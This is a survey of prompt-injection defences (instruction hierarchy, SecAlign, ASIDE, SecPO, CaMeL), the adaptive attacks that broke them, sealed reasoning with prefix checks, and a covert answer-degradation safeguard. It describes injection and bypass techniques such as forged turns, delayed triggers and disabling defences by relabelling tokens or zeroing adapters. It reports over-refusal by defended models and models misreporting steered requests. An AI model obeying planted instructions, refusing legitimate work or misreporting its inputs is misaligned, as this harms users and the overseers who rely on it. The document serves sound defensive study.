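Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that prompt injection succeeds because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They ranked system messages above user messages, put tool results last, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow that ranking.

Suppose the system message sets up a car sales bot. The model should answer in Spanish if a user asks, because that is compatible with selling cars, but it should refuse if the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. To create compatible examples, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and spread them over the levels of the hierarchy. The model had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicts, which included any instruction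 in a web page, it had to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by more than 30% against jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The model also refused harmless requests more often on two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks.

OpenAI's 2026 successor defines the ranking more exactly. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go down the levels. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

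Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for JSON, the model must respond in JSON without the PIN. If a tool result then contains a request for the PIN, the model ignores that request because no allowed response would satisfy it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning on deliberately easy tasks, such as including a certain word, so a failure usually meant the model had obeyed the wrong level of the instruction hierarchy. Another model wrote the conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it within a fixed number of attempts.

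A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password appears. So some tasks include a statement that the password isn't confidential, and count a refusal as a failure. Without those tasks, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, usually offering a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the responses, their success rate fell to 7.1%. Science and mathematics scores held up, but the win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

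Other papers have added more privilege levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and gives more weight to severe violations, such as a tool result overriding the platform's safety rules. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) labels each instruction with a privilege number and sets a rule for which number takes priority. This suits agents that receive instructions from many sources, but the numbers are text in the prompt, so the software has to keep outsiders from adding their own.

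Hierarchy training makes labelling mistakes more serious. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a trained model gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. If a developer pastes a web page into the user's message, the page gets the user's authority, and the training makes the model more likely to follow any instructions an attacker has put in the page.

### Reserved delimiters: StruQ and SecAlign

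*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes StruQ, a 2024 method that uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from untrusted data. A filter removes those tokens from the data before it reaches the model. Developers fine-tune a base model on ordinary examples and on examples where the data contains a planted instruction that the correct answer ignores.

Hand-written attacks on StruQ almost never worked. An automated attack called GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that produces the desired output, still succeeded about 60% of the time.

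SecAlign keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains the model on pairs of answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish named in the data, which contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe and the rejected one is about yoga. A program can build these pairs by joining strings, so they need no human labelling (*SecAlign*, 2024). In about 10% of the examples, the planted text also imitates a finished answer and a new instruction, much like ChatInject's forged turns.

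If x is the input with the planted question, the training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy frozen before training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, relative to the yoga answer, than it was under the copy.

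In SecAlign's original tests, even GCG attacks almost never succeeded. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) then applied the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that it made the model much less useful as an agent. The model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before the training and 6.2% after it.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

The cause was largely that SecAlign always put the planted instructions at the end of the data. The model could learn to ignore the last instruction in the input without checking which segment it was in. In AgentDojo, the system message contains instructions too, so the last instruction is often the user's real request. One model trained this way returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

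Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data, and they trained the model on answers it had written itself before the training instead of answers from an old OpenAI model. The model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with both changes, compared with 15.5% with only one.

The defended model did far better than the undefended one, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not fully explain. On three other models, the training lowered performance by one or two percentage points. Meta released the resulting Llama models, Meta-SecAlign-8B and Meta-SecAlign-70B, for commercial use. On the 70B model, attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent.

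Models can also learn to use the type of task as a shortcut. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who studied prefill awareness), in which models fine-tuned on fixed pairings of role and task could bypass the roles. For example, if the system message always contains the task and the user message always contains text to process, a model can do well by recognising what a task looks like.

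Memorised attacks create a similar problem. A model that ignores a hidden command to send off a file of passwords may do so because the command came from a web page, or because its training included many such commands. We can expect it to resist an unfamiliar command only in the first case, and a benchmark of familiar attacks can't distinguish the two.

### Marking every token

Delimiters mark only where a segment starts and ends, so the model has to track the role across what may be thousands of tokens. Segment embeddings instead mark each token with its role by adding a learned vector for that role to the token's embedding.

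Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. Tokens in the instructions keep their usual embeddings. For tokens in the data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the word "delete" had the embedding (3, 1). The model receives (3, 1) when the word is in the user's request and (−1, 3) when it is in an email. These vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Adding a segment embedding of (0.5, 0.5) would instead give (3.5, 1.5), which points in nearly the same direction as (3, 1).

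The software chooses the rotation by source, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing the wording. A forged delimiter in an email is rotated along with the rest of the email.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A high separation score means the model tends to follow the unrelated instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part. These are the scores for four of the models.

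| Model | Delimiters only | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Segment embeddings did no better than delimiters, perhaps because their effect fades in later layers. With either segment embeddings or ASIDE, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in the first layer. In later layers, its accuracy with segment embeddings dropped to about the level of the ordinary model, but stayed higher with ASIDE.

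The rotation also affects behaviour directly. The ASIDE model followed an injected instruction in the data almost twice as often when the researchers left that instruction's embeddings unrotated.

Average attack success over the six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of hidden instructions and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another set based on StruQ's attacks. On the second set, the drop varied widely between models. The rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Usefulness mostly stayed about the same, though one measure of it dropped from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues attribute that drop to a brittle test because another measure rose slightly.

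Of these methods, ASIDE gives the model the clearest signal, but it has had the least demanding tests. Zverev and colleagues used fixed attacks in single-turn conversations, so their results don't show how ASIDE would perform in an agent or against an attacker who adapts. Training an ASIDE model on strong attacks seems an obvious next step.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker tries an injection on the defended model and revises it based on the result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences this way and substantially or completely broke all of them. Their attack on StruQ worked in every case they tested. On AgentDojo, they raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%. Most attempts by their trained attacker imitated system-level prompts, which is another case of role confusion.

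Other attacks gave similar results. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker model on only 100 examples. The attacker succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B 87% of the time on the first try and almost always within ten tries. Pandya and colleagues, who had access to the weights, succeeded 75% and 57% of the time against two models trained with SecAlign.

An attacker can also delay the malicious action. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions that were triggered by a harmless later message from the user. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted every immediate injection but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones. When a delayed instruction was triggered, it was already in the conversation history, and the triggering message came from the trusted user. SecAlign's single-turn training had not covered this case.

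The newest results are much better. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) identifies two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign: it trained only on weak, fixed attacks, and its loss function compared the model with an undefended copy that had read the same injection.

Suppose the planted yoga question makes the copy nine times likelier to write about yoga than to give the recipe. A model that has reached even odds then counts as nine times better than the copy, although it still follows the injection half the time. SecPO instead gives the copy the clean input, replacing π₀(y | x) in the loss with π₀(y | x′), where x′ is the input without the planted text. If the copy is 1,000 times likelier to give the recipe on the clean input, a model at even odds falls far short of it, and training pushes harder on such examples.

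To get stronger attacks, the researchers had one model write injections and another score them, with 240 attempts for each training example. They saved the attacks from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows attack success on the Qwen model. SEP places unrelated instructions in a text, and DTaP contains difficult agent tasks with fixed attacks.

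| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, automated search, 800 tries | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, automated search, 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

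On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign looked like a strong defence against fixed attacks, but it made almost no difference against the search.

SecPO's 8.8% means the search succeeded on seven of 80 tasks. This is a large improvement, but a dedicated human might do better than the search. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. SecPO's results also cover only models that answer without reasoning, so they don't show whether the method would help against forged reasoning.

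Training on stronger attacks also helped a model that reasons. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to reason about how its actions relate to the user's task. Adaptive attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time after training on fixed attacks alone, 17.5% after training on attacks from a red-teaming model, and 7.5% with the full method. The model also completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with the full method, compared with 44.3% after training on fixed attacks.

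Training a model to ignore instructions in data now seems to reduce its usefulness very little. SecPO averaged 89.1% over six general benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for the undefended Qwen model. Both models also completed 71.7% of the tasks on a benchmark of 60 where a document legitimately affects what the model should do next. Meta-SecAlign-70B correctly reworded commands without carrying them out 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama model.

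### When the attacker writes the marks

All these methods assume that trusted software assigns the roles. Chen and colleagues state this in their threat model, where the attacker can change the untrusted text but not its label or the program that builds the input. They also exclude malicious users.

Someone who runs the model's weights can ignore the roles and delimiters. With ASIDE, the software labels each token 1 for data or 0 for instruction, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data tokens, so labeling every token 0 turns the rotation off.

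The training itself is also easy to undo when it comes as an adapter, a small set of changes to the original weights. Meta-SecAlign's changes have the form

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

where W₀ is an original weight matrix, B and A are the trained matrices, r is their fixed size and α is a number that the operator can set. Chen and colleagues suggest lowering α to trade some security for usefulness. At α = 0, the original model is back.

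The defences can still help an operator who wants an agent to ignore commands in emails, because that operator has no motive to mislabel the emails. But the same training can't stop an operator from misusing a model, and users of a hosted agent have to trust its software to label text correctly.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach limits what an injected instruction can do if the model obeys it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this from outside the model, by controlling the flow of instructions and data. One model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against a security policy before taking an action.

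If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the latest email, hidden text in that email can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan already exists. The hidden text might still make the second model extract the wrong address, so the policy has to prevent that, for example by requiring the user to confirm an address that came from an email. The design also works poorly for open-ended tasks, in which the agent can't know its next step until it has read the document. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining such systems with ASIDE, which could make the model that reads the untrusted text harder to mislead.

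## Sealed reasoning: Anthropic's preserved thinking and its counterparts at OpenAI and Google

Training can make a model less likely to accept forged reasoning. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also refuse any reasoning block the model did not write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all seal the reasoning they return to developers, so that a developer can pass it back to the model but can't read or change it. Since September 2026, some Claude models have also rejected their own reasoning if the developer has changed anything before it.

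### Why reasoning has to travel back

A basic message API keeps nothing between requests, so Claude loses its reasoning when it calls a tool in the middle of a response, unless the developer sends that reasoning back. For example, Claude might ask for a transaction log while working out why a payment failed. When the log arrives in a new request, Claude needs its earlier reasoning to know why it asked for the log and which explanations it had already ruled out. Anthropic therefore requires developers to send thinking blocks back with tool results. For blocks from earlier turns, it only recommends this. Developers may leave out older blocks, but not one between two they keep.

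The provider could store the reasoning instead. OpenAI lets developers continue a stored response by sending its ID. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a similar beta feature, available in Claude's API since 2 November, that keeps a conversation on the server until five minutes after the last request. But some customers don't want a provider to store their data, and many programs keep their own history. In both cases, the reasoning passes through the developer's computer.

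Signatures and encryption protect the reasoning. A signature is a value computed from a text with a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one for a different text. Encryption makes the text unreadable without the key. The `signature` field of a Claude thinking block holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and lets the server verify that Claude wrote it. A block can also include readable text, but this is a summary by another model, and newer models leave it out unless the developer asks for it. If a developer puts their own text in the empty text field, the server ignores it and uses the encrypted copy.

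Here is a simplified design for such a block, which may differ from Anthropic's. Let r be the reasoning and p everything that came before it. The server computes a fingerprint H(p), a short number that changes if any character of p changes, and returns

s = Seal_K( r, H(p), model, account )

where K is a key that only the provider has. When the block comes back in a conversation with the history p′, the server opens s and checks whether

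H(p′) = H(p)

A plain signature on r would show only that Claude wrote the reasoning. Including H(p) also ties the reasoning to one conversation.

### What the prefix check compares

Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* calls this comparison the prefix check. The check covers the system prompt, the tool list and every earlier message.

Suppose a bicycle shop's support agent has a system prompt that allows refunds of up to $50. In the first turn, a customer asks to return a helmet, and Claude produces thinking block A and an answer. In the second turn, the customer gives an order number, and Claude produces block B and another answer. The customer then writes a third message, and the shop decides to raise the limit to $80. The result depends on how the developer makes the change.

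| What the developer does before the third answer | Block A | Block B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | valid | valid | Claude continues with all its reasoning and the old limit |
| edits the system prompt | fails | fails | an error, or an answer without either block |
| rewords the customer's second message | valid | fails | an error, or an answer without block B |
| adds a system message after the customer's third message | valid | valid | Claude sees the new limit and keeps its reasoning |

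An edit affects only the thinking blocks that come after it, so changing the system prompt affects all of them. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, a request containing an affected block fails with a 400 error and the message "The block is bound to a different conversation." The message usually includes what changed, and resending the same request won't help.

The developer can restore the old prompt or set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` so that the server drops the failing blocks. After a drop, Claude still sees the customer's messages and its own answers, but it has to redo any work recorded only in its reasoning, such as why the helmet qualified for a refund. The third answer comes with a new block tied to the new system prompt. Blocks A and B can stay in the history, because Anthropic doesn't count a dropped block as a change.

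A block also works only with certain models. On Anthropic's own API, reasoning can mostly be passed to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. Claude Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but its own blocks can be read only by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for verified organisations. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the server drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error. If the conversation later returns to Fable 5.2, the model can read that reasoning again, provided the developer has kept the blocks.

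For four of the models, a block also works only with the account that produced it or a linked account, such as another in the same parent organisation. The API drops blocks from any other account without returning an error. It can also leave out reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing.

Anthropic introduced the rules model by model.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Accounts that get the prefix check by default | Blocks tied to the account |
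|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | created on or after 31 August | no |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | created on or after 31 August | no |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | created on or after 31 August | yes |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | created on or after 31 August | yes |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | all | yes |

When an older account uses one of the first four models, an edited request still succeeds and Claude still receives the block. Since 14 September, developers have been able to set the API to report these mismatches, so they can find where their own software makes the edits before they switch to a model that enforces the check.

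### Distillation first, then privacy

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help-centre article with the same title as the documentation page, gives distillation as the reason for the change. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another, which Anthropic's terms forbid without permission. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps to an answer as well as the answer. The article describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts.

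Encryption was supposed to hide Claude's reasoning from people who wanted to distill it into other models. But people had found ways to expose it by altering the conversation around a genuine encrypted block, and they had described the technique publicly. With the prefix check, the server no longer shows Claude an old block if the conversation before it has changed. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

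Anthropic presents this partly as a safety measure, since a copied model can acquire Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic also says reasoning can't move down to weaker models because their weaker safeguards might let them reveal reasoning that the stronger model would protect.

The article gives no figures for how much reasoning people obtained this way or how much the check has reduced it. It says only that the change should make distillers' campaigns more difficult. Distillers can still train on Claude's answers and on the summaries of its reasoning.

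Privacy is the main reason Anthropic gives for tying blocks to accounts. Suppose the bicycle shop's developer removes the customer's address from the visible messages in a conversation, then posts it in a public bug report. Claude may have repeated the address in its reasoning, where the developer can't see it. If the block worked in any account, a stranger could load it and try to extract the address. The account check prevents this for the four models that have it, but blocks from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 lack that protection.

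Encryption is part of the problem, because the developer could have found and deleted the address if the reasoning had been readable. To remove a secret from a history, Anthropic advises deleting every thinking block after the secret first appears. The account check also helps against distillation, because distillers can't move collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

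Anthropic also tries to stop people from getting the reasoning by asking for it. Several models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels these refusals `reasoning_extraction`. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for them even when they come before any output, because it measures few false positives in this category, though it doesn't say how few. A developer who innocently asks Claude to write out its thinking could still be refused. Anthropic advises developers to read the summaries instead.

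### Adding to a conversation without rewriting it

Developers often have good reasons to change a running conversation. An agent may need a new tool or rule, or its history may have grown too long. To allow for this, Anthropic lets developers add to the history and does any shortening on its own server.

The new system message in the bicycle example is one of the permitted routes. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many companies' models, dates Opus 4.8, the first Claude model to accept such messages, to 28 May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, these messages take precedence over the user and the original system prompt in later turns. Developers could no longer write the start of Claude's turn once prefill ended, but they can now give instructions with the operator's authority at many points in a conversation.

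A web page pasted into a system message would also get the operator's authority, so Anthropic tells developers to keep outside content in tool results. But Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic trained to resist instructions in tool results, can mistake a genuine system message directly after a tool result for untrusted content and ignore it. For those two models, Anthropic therefore advises developers to put anything the user types during a task in a user turn.

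Many agents also insert short reminders, such as one to request several files at once, and delete them later so that they don't pile up. Deleting one now breaks the reasoning that follows it. Developers can instead mark a reminder to expire at the next user message or tool result. The text stays in the history the developer sends, but Claude no longer receives it and the developer doesn't pay for it.

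The original tool list stays fixed, and the developer adds a system message to offer or withdraw a tool from that point on. Since 22 September, a beta feature has also let the developer use that message to define a tool that did not exist when the conversation began.

Shortening a long history is harder because a summary replaces messages that the check compares. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* sets out the options. If the developer's own program summarises the old messages and keeps the last few turns, the reasoning in those turns fails the check. Since 14 September, developers have been able to ask the server for a summary written by Claude. The server returns it as a signed block, which the developer sends in place of the old messages, and the reasoning in the recent turns can stay valid. Developers can write the prompt for the summary, but they can't replace the summary with their own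 and keep that reasoning.

Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the server can also clear old tool results or thinking according to rules, just before the text reaches Claude, while the developer keeps the full history. These deletions never invalidate reasoning, so Anthropic can still change the history in ways that developers can't.

### What the change costs developers

Anthropic expects client-side summarising to be the most common reason an integration needs changes. Less obvious habits also fail the check, such as putting the current time in the system prompt, which invalidates all earlier reasoning on every turn. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers' models, published a migration checklist for Fable 5.1 that covers reminders, changes of effort level and forced tool use. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything.

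Dropping the failing blocks is the quickest fix, but Anthropic warns that it can greatly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

Careful developers had another reason to avoid rewriting a conversation's history. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and cached, but the discount applies only to the text before the first edit. On Sonnet 5.5, fresh input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs 10 cents. Rereading a history of 200,000 tokens therefore costs 2 cents from the cache, but 40 cents after an edit to the system prompt. A program that already kept its history stable to save money probably needs few changes.

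Sealed blocks can also fail when the developer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), an incident report from 23 January, describes invalid-signature errors in conversations that moved between Anthropic's API and Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic advised customers not to mix the platforms. Even after the fix, responses from an eight-hour window could cause errors on a different platform.

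### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's version is an encrypted reasoning item. OpenAI's API reference page *Input Items* lists the encrypted content as an optional field developers can request. It lets developers continue a conversation when OpenAI does not store the responses, according to a definition quoted in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

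Developers who manage their own history should send the reasoning items back, according to the specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. A forum user in *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?* says this is optional and developers can remove the items if they don't help the application.

OpenAI does check which organisation a reasoning item came from. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe in *Incident Report* how LiteLLM spread the requests of one conversation over several OpenAI keys to balance the load. If a follow-up request used a key from another organisation, OpenAI could not verify the encrypted reasoning and rejected the request, which interrupted the service but made the fault obvious. Claude's API would have dropped the block and answered anyway, which may leave a developer wondering why the answers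 got worse.

Google calls its version a thought signature. For Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google's documentation required developers to send back the signatures attached to tool calls in the current turn, and the API returned a 400 error if one was missing. Sending back the signature was optional for ordinary text answers, though Google warned that omitting it could make the reasoning worse. Google also provided placeholder values that let developers skip the check when they bring in tool calls from another model.

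| | Anthropic, newest models | OpenAI | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer carries | encrypted reasoning, with an optional summary | encrypted reasoning, if requested | an encrypted thought signature |
| What the server checks | origin, everything before the block, the model, and on some models the account | whether it can verify the item, including its organisation | whether tool calls in the current turn have their signatures |
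| What happens on failure | an error or a dropped block after an edit; a dropped block after a change of model or account | an error | an error |
| What developers may leave out | reasoning from earlier turns, with some limits | reasoning items, according to a forum user | signatures on ordinary text |

OpenAI's servers can shorten, or compact, long histories too. In the example in OpenAI's *Compaction*, the server starts compacting at 200,000 tokens. Developers can also request compaction through a separate endpoint.

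### What sealing protects and what users lose

Sealing improves security because nobody without the key can put invented text in Claude's native reasoning block through the API. The model therefore has better grounds to trust the block's contents. The prefix check also detects when genuine reasoning has been moved to a different conversation. Suppose Claude once reasoned that the user had confirmed a deletion, and a developer's software moved that block into a conversation where the user had confirmed nothing. A signature on the reasoning alone would still be valid, but the prefix check would detect the move.

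The protection covers only the reasoning. A developer can remove all the thinking blocks from a finished conversation and rewrite any visible message, including Claude's answers. Forged reasoning in a web page also gets past the check because it arrives as ordinary text, not as a sealed block.

In exchange, users lose access to the full reasoning they pay for, since none of Anthropic's display settings returns it. A company that wants to monitor its own agent gets a summary written by another model, and that summary may leave out important details.

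Users also find it harder to move their conversations, because they can take the visible messages to a competitor but not the reasoning. Another provider's model can take a turn in a Claude conversation, as plain text at the end, without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. An OpenAI customer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that the API doesn't release encrypted reasoning for stored responses, which had broken workflows such as moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days. Third-party software can add further problems. A reply on the forum of the code editor Cursor, in *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed*, calls the return of encrypted reasoning "currently unreliable" for users who bring their own API key.

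A provider could protect integrity and privacy with less secrecy. It could return readable text with a signature to show that the reasoning is genuine and in its original place. The account check protects a leaked transcript only if the block is encrypted, but the provider could still show the reasoning to the account's owner on request. However, distillers also hold accounts, and Anthropic can't easily tell them from honest customers, so it hides the reasoning from everyone to prevent distillation.

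Sealing Claude's reasoning benefits Anthropic commercially because it makes Claude harder to copy and keeps part of each customer's work tied to Claude. The safety argument is still plausible. Reasoning can contain harmful details and is useful to forgers, so Anthropic would have a reason to restrict it even without competitors.

The prefix check seems easier to justify than hiding the full reasoning. The check makes the reasoning more trustworthy and takes little away from developers who are willing to use the permitted routes. Hiding the full reasoning has greater drawbacks, and outsiders can't judge whether it is worthwhile until Anthropic publishes evidence of how much distillation it prevents.

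## The provider as writer: Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 and the published rules on authority

A company that runs a model on its own servers can write anywhere in the token string and alter the model's computation as it answers. Sealed reasoning keeps customers from doing this but does not limit the company. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was using this power to weaken some answers without telling the people who asked for them. It ended the secrecy within two days.

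### What Anthropic did

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to inform users whenever this happened.

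Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card, not in the launch post. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original paragraph. The safeguard covered requests about frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" to make it less effective without notifying users.

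Anthropic said it added the measure because it feared accelerating other developers, who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. Roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected if they each sent an average amount of traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or about 3% if they each sent ten times the average.

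### The objections and the reversal

Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the model would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of medical research.

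Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading lab would not use its top model for such work but others still could (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

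On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction and now also cited national security, saying, for example, that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Making the safeguard visible addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

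Anthropic (2026) describes the replacement in the revised system card. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model and the user learns which model answered. In the API, the server blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have another model answer automatically. The response then records the switch.

### The ways a provider can write

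The three methods in the original paragraph work differently, and providers have several others.

| What the provider does | What changes | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| sets a system prompt in its own app | text before the conversation | what the provider publishes |
| inserts a reminder during a chat | text, sometimes at the end of the user's message | usually nothing, unless the model mentions it |
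| adds text to an API request | the prompt the developer sent | nothing, unless the provider documents it |
| rewrites the request | the user's own words | nothing, unless the provider reports it |
| steers activations or switches on an adapter | the computation, with no change to the text | nothing, unless the provider reports it |
| sends the request to another model | the model that answers | the switch, if the provider reports it |

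System prompts are the most familiar of these. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the one for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the intended effect but don't give the new wording. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its apps. It also used one to address most of the weaknesses Fable 5 had shown in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Developers who use the API don't get that prompt, so they don't get the correction.

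Reminders are harder to notice. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic tells the model that it may add reminders when a classifier flags a message or when a conversation becomes long. Some go at the end of the user's message, and Anthropic warns that users can write imitations there. Real reminders and forgeries can therefore appear in the same segment, and the model has to tell them apart by their content.

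Even a harmless-looking insertion can cause trouble. In an early 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the company was inserting a date into prompts and breaking evaluations. A developer comparing two test runs needs the model to receive the same input both times, which an inserted date prevents.

Steering leaves the text alone. At a chosen layer of the model, software replaces the activations h with

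h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead produces an adapter, like Meta-SecAlign's, which the server could apply only to flagged requests. With either method, a complete log of the tokens would show the user's request exactly as written.

Asking the model what happened probably wouldn't help. A model might quote a rewritten prompt, since the prompt is in the string. But in Ou's experiments, models whose activations had been changed misreported their own requests and sometimes invented explanations for the conflict.

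In Anthropic's tests, early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress compared with the unmodified model. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns.

### OpenAI's ranking of authority

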